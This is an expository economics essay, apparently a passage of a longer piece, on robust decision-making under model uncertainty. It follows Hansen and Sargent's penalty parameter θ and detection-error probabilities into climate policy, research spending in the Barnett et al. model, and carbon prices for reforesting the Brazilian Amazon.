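The objection does apply when the two penalties differ, because a preference for known odds violates the principle. Whether that preference is a mistake is a matter of judgment. Ellsberg reported in 1961 that some sophisticated people, including Savage, stuck to their choices after he pointed out the conflict with the axioms. That is some evidence against Sims's prediction. The trader's sure loss also depends on her judging each sale separately. If she considered the two tickets together, she would see that they were worth a dollar and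 refuse.

Sims also complained that studies of robust monetary policy examined small errors in the coefficients of a linear model but took for granted much bigger things that nobody knew, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether interest rates could hit zero and the central bank lose control of deflation. His complaint has held up well, since the Federal Reserve cut its policy rate almost to zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years.

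Worst-case probabilities are baseline probabilities multiplied by a number, so a disaster with a baseline probability of zero keeps that probability for every value of θ. The method therefore protects against wrong odds on outcomes in the baseline, but not against outcomes the modeler left out. Hansen and Sargent can reply, correctly, that a better baseline would include those outcomes, but then much of the protection comes from the choice of baseline.

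Sims wanted policymakers to use the calculations to question a prior, and to throw out the result if the implied beliefs made no sense. Hansen and Sargent also recommend inspecting the worst-case probabilities, so in practice the two sides are closer than their principles suggest.

### Pessimism and changing plans

A common and fair criticism of pure worst-case reasoning is that it leads to bad policy in ordinary times. It would reject the risky policy even if the chance of the bad outcome were one in a million. The penalty prevents this. With θ = 20 and those odds, the risky policy's robust value is almost exactly 10. Hansen and Sargent warn that attending only to bad outcomes can produce extreme policies, and they present the penalty as a way to balance the best guess against the feared errors.

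Several early studies found that central banks that guard against wrong models would respond more forcefully to news, which worried critics who thought uncertainty should make policymakers careful. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, argues that this is not a general result and that the response depends on which error the bank fears. A bank has reason to act strongly if it fears that inflation may be more persistent than it thought, and reason to hold back if it fears that the effects of its own tools may be unpredictable.

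Inconsistency over time is a harder problem. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A player's ticket wins on yellow, and she must add either red or black as a second winning color. If she judges by the worst case, she adds black, because black and yellow make up 60 of the 90 balls, whereas red and yellow might make up only 30. Someone then draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. Black might now have no chance, while red has at least a one in three chance, so she wants to switch to red. An expected-utility maximizer would never pay to undo her own plan like this.

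One response is to choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume this in their main example, deliberately setting the problem aside. The assumption is awkward for a government, which cannot bind its successors. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed enlarging the set of models until the plans became consistent, but Hansen and Sargent found that this can make the decision problem degenerate when the decision-maker also fears misspecification. A third option is to apply the penalties afresh in each period, which makes plans consistent but may lead to choices that are not admissible.

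In the chapter's version with a single model and discounted penalties, planning once and deciding period by period give the same answer. They conflict when the decision-maker also doubts the weights on several models. No known way of resolving the conflict keeps everything Savage's rule offers.

### Choosing the penalty

Everything in the example depends on θ, and the theory does not determine its value. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, note that if the decision-maker allows for too many kinds of error, the analysis may not be very useful. θ is also hard to choose by introspection, because it is measured in the same units as the payoffs and few people know intuitively what a value of 20 or 100 means.

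Hansen and Sargent suggest varying the penalties and seeing how the decision and the worst-case probabilities change. In the example, the government would learn that the choice switches at θ = 48, where the worst-case chance of the bad outcome is about 17%. It could then discuss whether 17% is worth guarding against, which is an easier question.

Economists also use detection-error probabilities, which Hansen and Sargent developed with Evan Anderson. They consider a fear reasonable only if the available data could not easily have shown it to be false. Suppose other governments have tried the risky policy 50 times, with independent results. A statistician who sees the record must guess whether the true chance of failure is the baseline 10% or the worst case, which were equally likely beforehand. The detection-error probability is the chance that the best guess is wrong. It is 50% if the two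 are impossible to tell apart and close to zero if they are easy to distinguish.

At θ = 100 the worst case is 13%, and the statistician would be wrong about 37% of the time. At θ = 20 the worst case is 33%, and the statistician would be wrong only about 2% of the time, so this θ guards against a worst case that 50 trials would almost certainly have revealed. Economists often choose θ to make the error rate 10% or 20%. At the switching point, θ = 48, the error rate is about 23%, so meeting either standard requires a somewhat lower θ, which leads to the safe policy. After 200 trials the error rate at the switching point would be about 7%, and either standard would lead to the risky policy. A longer record justifies more trust in the baseline. The choice between 10% and 20% is still a convention, but it is easier to debate than θ itself.

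The method works here because the record covers the same policy, but it helps much less with a policy that nobody has tried. The two economies in the inflation example have identical histories, so a statistician using those histories to tell them apart would be wrong half the time, however long the histories were. In such a case, past data place no limit on how far the decision-maker should distrust the model, and the choice of θ has to rest on judgment about how people would respond to the new policy.

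## Does uncertainty about climate change call for action or delay?

Past data do little to reduce uncertainty about climate policy, because no modern economy has existed in a world 3°C warmer than before industrialization. One response is to wait. Suppose a program costs $100 billion and will prevent either $40 billion or $180 billion in damage, with equal odds. Starting now gains $10 billion on average. A government that will learn the answer in ten years can wait, spend the money only if the higher figure is correct, and gain $40 billion on average. Waiting has this advantage because the government can't recover money it has already spent on the wrong power stations.

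This assumes that delay costs nothing. If ten more years of emissions make more than $60 billion of damage unavoidable in the bad case, starting now is better. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) point out in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* that uncertainty also raises the expected cost of warming, because damage rises faster than temperature. If damage grows with the square of warming, an even chance of 1.5°C or 4.5°C means 25% more damage on average than a certain 3°C. Waiting may also never produce an answer. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern, warns in *Credible Climate Planning* that research may never give complete knowledge of what policies do.

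Hansen leans toward action. In Carry the Two's *Lars Peter Hansen on Uncertainties in the Age of Climate Change* (2025), a podcast interview, he said that it may be prudent to act on the possibility of a bad outcome before anyone is confident that it will happen. *2026 Bradley Lecture*, an event page from the American statistics institute NISS, lists an after-dinner talk by him at the University of Georgia titled "Why Uncertainty Can be a Call to Action". But he is wary of experts who claim too much. In his slides for *Beyond Risk* (2026), he describes himself as haunted by Friedrich Hayek's warning, in his 1974 Nobel address, that some people will pretend to have precise answers as long as the public expects them.

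### A model with two surprises

*Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that Hansen and three coauthors built to study the choice between action and delay. In the model, an imagined planner runs the world economy, deciding each year how much carbon to emit and how to divide output among consumption, ordinary investment and research into clean technology. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the size of the cut. A 10% cut costs 0.05% of output, a 50% cut costs about 6%, and a complete halt costs 50%.

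Warming is proportional to the total carbon emitted so far. Barnett and colleagues combine nine models of the carbon cycle with 16 models of temperature, which gives 144 estimates of how much warming a ton of carbon causes. The average is 1.86°C per trillion tons.

Two sudden events can change the planner's situation. In the first, at some point between 1.5°C and 2.5°C of warming, the planner learns which of 20 curves correctly describes the damage from high temperatures. If this happens at 2°C, the curves imply that 3°C of warming would reduce consumption by between 2% and 17%. The second event is the discovery of a technology, such as cheap nuclear fusion, that makes fossil fuel unnecessary and stops further warming. The chance of this discovery starts at about 1.2% a year and rises as research adds to the stock of knowledge.

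In this model, warming is the only source of new information about damages, so a planner who waits for more information has to accept more warming.

The planner has baseline probabilities for four things: the productivity of capital, the climate's response to carbon, the damage from warming, and the arrival of the clean technology. The planner doubts all of them and uses the penalty method to guard against errors. For a sudden event, the rule is

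worst-case chance per year = baseline chance per year × exp(−change in welfare/θ)

Welfare here is in logarithms of consumption, so reasonable values of θ are far smaller than in the earlier examples. At θ = 0.1, an event as bad as a permanent 10% fall in consumption becomes about 2.9 times as likely, and one as good as a permanent 10% rise becomes about 0.39 times as likely. At θ = 0.05, these multipliers are 8.2 and 0.15.

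### Pricing warming and knowledge

The planner's choices depend on marginal valuations, which measure the social worth of a small change today in something that lasts, such as the temperature or the stock of knowledge. Hansen calculates them as an investor would value a share, by adding up expected future dividends and discounting the later ones. A little extra knowledge has three kinds of dividends. It changes future consumption directly, makes the discovery more likely each year, and leaves society better prepared when news about damages arrives.

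The planner uses worst-case probabilities to calculate the expected cost of an extra bit of warming today. These probabilities put more weight on the severe damage curves, which raises that cost. They also put more weight on a late discovery, so the planner expects the world to burn fossil fuel for longer and add much more warming to today's.

Barnett and colleagues compare a planner who fully trusts the baseline with two who do not. The figures are for the start of the simulation:

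| | Full trust | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon emissions (billion tons a year) | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |
| Social cost of warming | 54.7 | 94.6 | 187.3 |
| Social value of research | 3.16 | 4.76 | 7.27 |
| Research spending (% of output) | 0.63 | 1.44 | 3.34 |
| Chance that the discovery comes before the damage news | 60% | 47% | 22% |

The social cost in the table is the cost of a small rise in temperature. Since the model's economy starts at $85 trillion a year, a rough conversion gives carbon prices of about $28, $49 and $100 per ton of carbon dioxide.

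The cost of warming more than triples from the first column to the last, but emissions fall by only 9%, because the cost of cutting one more ton rises with the square of the cut. With no climate policy, the model's economy would emit 10.2 billion tons. The trusting planner cuts that by 9% and the most doubtful planner by 17%. Avoiding one more ton costs nearly four times as much after the larger cut as after the smaller one.

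Research spending increases more than fivefold, to 3.34% of output, which would exceed the share the world now spends on all research. For comparison, Barnett and colleagues chose the model's parameters so that, in a simpler version without these doubts, research spending would peak below 0.5% of output, about the level of America's largest past research programs.

To see which doubts matter most, they activate one source of uncertainty at a time. At θ = 0.1, doubt about technology alone raises research spending to 1.23% of output, close to the 1.44% with all four sources active. Doubt about damages alone raises it only to 0.67%, and doubt about the climate's response leaves it at 0.63%. Doubt about the productivity of capital lowers it slightly. Doubt about technology also accounts for most of the increase in the cost of warming.

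Hansen told Carry the Two that this ranking was a bit of a surprise, since many people had expected damages to dominate. His earlier comparisons could not have produced it because they did not include the chance that research would succeed. In "Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change" (2020), Barnett, Brock and Hansen studied uncertainty about the climate and about damages. In "Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy" (2022), they compared three sources of uncertainty: how emissions change the carbon in the air, how that carbon changes temperature, and how temperature harms the economy.

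The caution of the planner in the last column is easier to defend as distrust of the probabilities than as a dislike of known risks. Leaving aside the weights on the climate models, a planner with θ = 0.1 makes the same choices as one who fully trusts the baseline and has a risk aversion of 11. At θ = 0.05 the equivalent risk aversion is 21, which is as hard to believe as the 19 that stock prices seemed to require. In a version of the model with no damage news, the median wait for the discovery rises from 33 years to 43 at θ = 0.1 and 66 at θ = 0.05, and nobody can confidently rule out that a technology like fusion will take 66 years.

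### Why doubt increases research

The planner spends more on research despite becoming less sure that it will pay off soon, whereas an investor who becomes less sure of a project usually puts less money into it. Hansen explained to Carry the Two that a discovery removes much of the uncertainty about the future, which is worth more to someone who is more averse to uncertainty.

The formulas in the paper show how the two effects combine. Let the gain be the improvement in welfare that a discovery would bring. Then a slightly higher chance of discovery is worth, per unit of probability,

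θ × [1 − exp(−gain/θ)]

A planner who fully trusts the baseline and expects a discovery to bring a gain of 0.03, equivalent to about 3% more consumption forever, values the extra chance of that discovery at 0.03. If the planner has doubts about the baseline, so that θ falls to 0.1, and the gain stays the same, the value drops to 0.026. But doubt also makes the world without the discovery look worse, which can increase the gain. If the gain doubles to 0.06 with θ still at 0.1, the value rises to 0.045.

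The formula also shows why the effect must eventually reverse. The value can never exceed θ, however large the gain, so a planner with a tiny θ has little reason to spend on research. In the version with no damage news, research spending rises from 0.75% of output under full trust to 2.83% at θ = 0.05 and 2.88% at θ = 0.01, then drops to 1.55% at θ = 0.007. The reversal has little practical relevance, because a planner with θ = 0.007 would treat an event equivalent to a permanent 10% loss of consumption as about three million times more likely than the baseline implies.

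In the full model, Hansen's explanation is only partial. In the paper's breakdown, the social value of research is about 4.6 units higher at θ = 0.05 than under full trust. About 70% of the increase comes from the value of having more knowledge when news about damages arrives, and less than a quarter from the value of making the discovery more likely. Research is therefore partly insurance. If damages turn out to be severe, the world will want the clean technology quickly, and past research will have brought it closer.

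Unlike a planner for the whole world, who collects all the benefits of a discovery, a private firm collects only some and also has to worry about what governments will do. Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty* reports that firms postpone investment and cut research when climate policy becomes less predictable. The model's result therefore supports public research or steady policy, but does not predict that uncertainty will make companies spend more.

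Public research has its own problems. *What is the relevant uncertainty for climate change policy?* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, accepts that uncertain damages are a reason to buy insurance, but adds that the insurance may not work, since a government might pass a carbon tax too weak to transform the energy system. Hansen raised a similar worry at the 2022 Warwick Economics Summit. According to a press release by Bahnemann, he said that governments have a poor record as venture capitalists because politics distorts their choices. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the stakes may be large enough to justify the effort of at least partly overcoming such distortions, which they do not model.

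### Acting before the news

The planner in the model acts before the damage news arrives and adjusts the plan afterward. At θ = 0.1, median research spending just before the news is 3.1% of output. Just after it, spending is below 0.6% in a tenth of the simulations and above 6.5% in another tenth, depending on which damage curve is correct. Emissions respond less, with a median fall of 10% to 12%.

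These results partly support both sides of the debate. Information is valuable because the planner changes course sharply when it arrives. But the planner does not hold back research while waiting, and a planner with more doubts does more of it early. The case for waiting is stronger for emissions cuts, because the planner leaves part of them until after the news. This delay depends partly on the assumption that deep cuts are very expensive before the discovery.

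### Neural networks as a way to solve the model

These results require a lot of computation. The planner's welfare depends on capital, knowledge and temperature, and the program has to find the best choice for every combination of them. With 100 possible values for each, there are a million combinations, and adding three more quantities would raise that to a trillion.

Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2023), with Hansen again a coauthor, used neural networks to get around this problem in *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty*. Their model has dirty capital, which causes emissions, clean capital, which is less productive at first, and knowledge. A neural network is a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers. Here it takes the state of the economy and the climate as its input, and its output is an estimate of welfare, V. In the 2026 model, where the planner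 discounts the future at 1% a year, the correct V has to satisfy an equation of this form in every state:

0.01 × V = 0.01 × log(consumption after damages) + expected yearly change in V

The expected change uses the worst-case probabilities and includes the penalty. To solve an equation like this, a program picks many states at random, measures how far apart the equation's two sides are, and adjusts the network to close the gap. It also adjusts the planner's choices to raise welfare and the imagined opponent's probabilities to lower it. After enough rounds, the network gives a good approximation for states the program never sampled.

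The network is trained on the model's own equations, not on data from actual economies or climates. If the damage curves are wrong, a better network will only solve a flawed model more accurately. It does let economists drop simplifications they once needed to make a model solvable.

### The charge of false precision

The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that models of this kind are close to useless for policy because their creators more or less invent the damage curves. He might add that a result such as 3.34% of output suggests knowledge that nobody has. Hansen accepts much of the premise. In his August 2026 slides, he quotes the economist Noah Kaufman, who wrote in *The Atlantic* that the full effects of climate change are unknowable.

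He replies that the numbers are not forecasts. Barnett and colleagues use them to illustrate mechanisms that may be important, and leave the choice of θ to society. The purpose is to find which assumptions a decision is sensitive to, so that researchers know where better information would help.

The paper's own checks help in judging this reply. If halting emissions before the discovery would cost 10% of output instead of 50%, which is close to the figure William Nordhaus and others have used, research spending at θ = 0.05 falls from about 3.2% of output to 0.64%. That is still more than the 0.31% spent under full trust. Raising the planner's discount rate from 1% to 2% a year halves the social value of research at θ = 0.1, but that value still increases as θ falls. The direction of the result also stays the same when the clean technology requires two discoveries in a row.

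Within this family of models, the direction of the result is fairly robust but the amount is not, so the paper is not good evidence that the world should spend 3% of its output on clean research.

The ranking of the four uncertainties may also depend on the model's assumptions. The worst case for damages can be no worse than the most severe of the 20 curves, whereas technology can have a larger effect because a single discovery ends all emissions. A model with more extreme damage curves, or one in which clean energy improves gradually, might rank the uncertainties differently.

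### Carbon prices in the Amazon

Hansen's study of the Brazilian Amazon depends less on assumed damages, because he and his coauthors take the price of carbon as given and examine how Brazil would use its land. In *Carbon Prices, Forest Conservation and Reforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Assunção, Hansen and colleagues (2026) model the choice between cattle and forest at many separate sites. Clearing a site releases carbon and letting it regrow absorbs carbon, while cattle prices vary unpredictably. Each site's productivity is also uncertain, so they solve the model both with and without aversion to ambiguity about productivity.

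Suppose a hectare of pasture earns $100 a year and would absorb 8 tons of carbon dioxide a year if it returned to forest. At a carbon dioxide price of $7 a ton, the forest is worth $56 a year, so the owner keeps the cattle. At $22 a ton it is worth $176, and the owner does better to let the trees grow.

The $7 is the study's estimate of the price Brazil implicitly put on each ton of emissions in the past, judging by the cattle income it gave up to keep forest standing. The data come from the Brazilian Amazon, which makes up 60% of the largest tropical forest on earth, according to *Carbon prices and reforestation of tropical forests* by Scheinkman (2024), one of the coauthors. According to *Carbon Prices and Forest Preservation Over Space and Time*, a summary of the 2023 version of the study, payments of at least $15 a ton on top of the $7 would lead to large-scale reforestation. Payments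 above $20 could keep or take more than 39 billion tons of carbon dioxide out of the air over 30 years, roughly what the world now emits from fossil fuels in one year.

The cost to farmers would be modest because, as Climate Policy Initiative's *The ForestClimate Nexus for the Brazilian Amazon* (2025) reports, the land that can store the most carbon tends to be poor farmland. Climate Policy Initiative's *Carbon and the Fate of the Amazon*, also based on the 2023 version, estimates carbon revenue of $320 billion over 30 years, enough to replace the lost cattle income. These results assume efficient land use. Illegal clearing, disputed land titles and buyers who stop paying could reduce the gains.

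By the rough conversion above, even the planner who fully trusts the baseline would pay about $28 for a ton of carbon dioxide, more than the $22 at which large-scale reforestation begins. The planner who doubts the baseline most would pay $100. Although their estimates of the cost of warming differ widely, both would pay Brazil to regrow the forest now.
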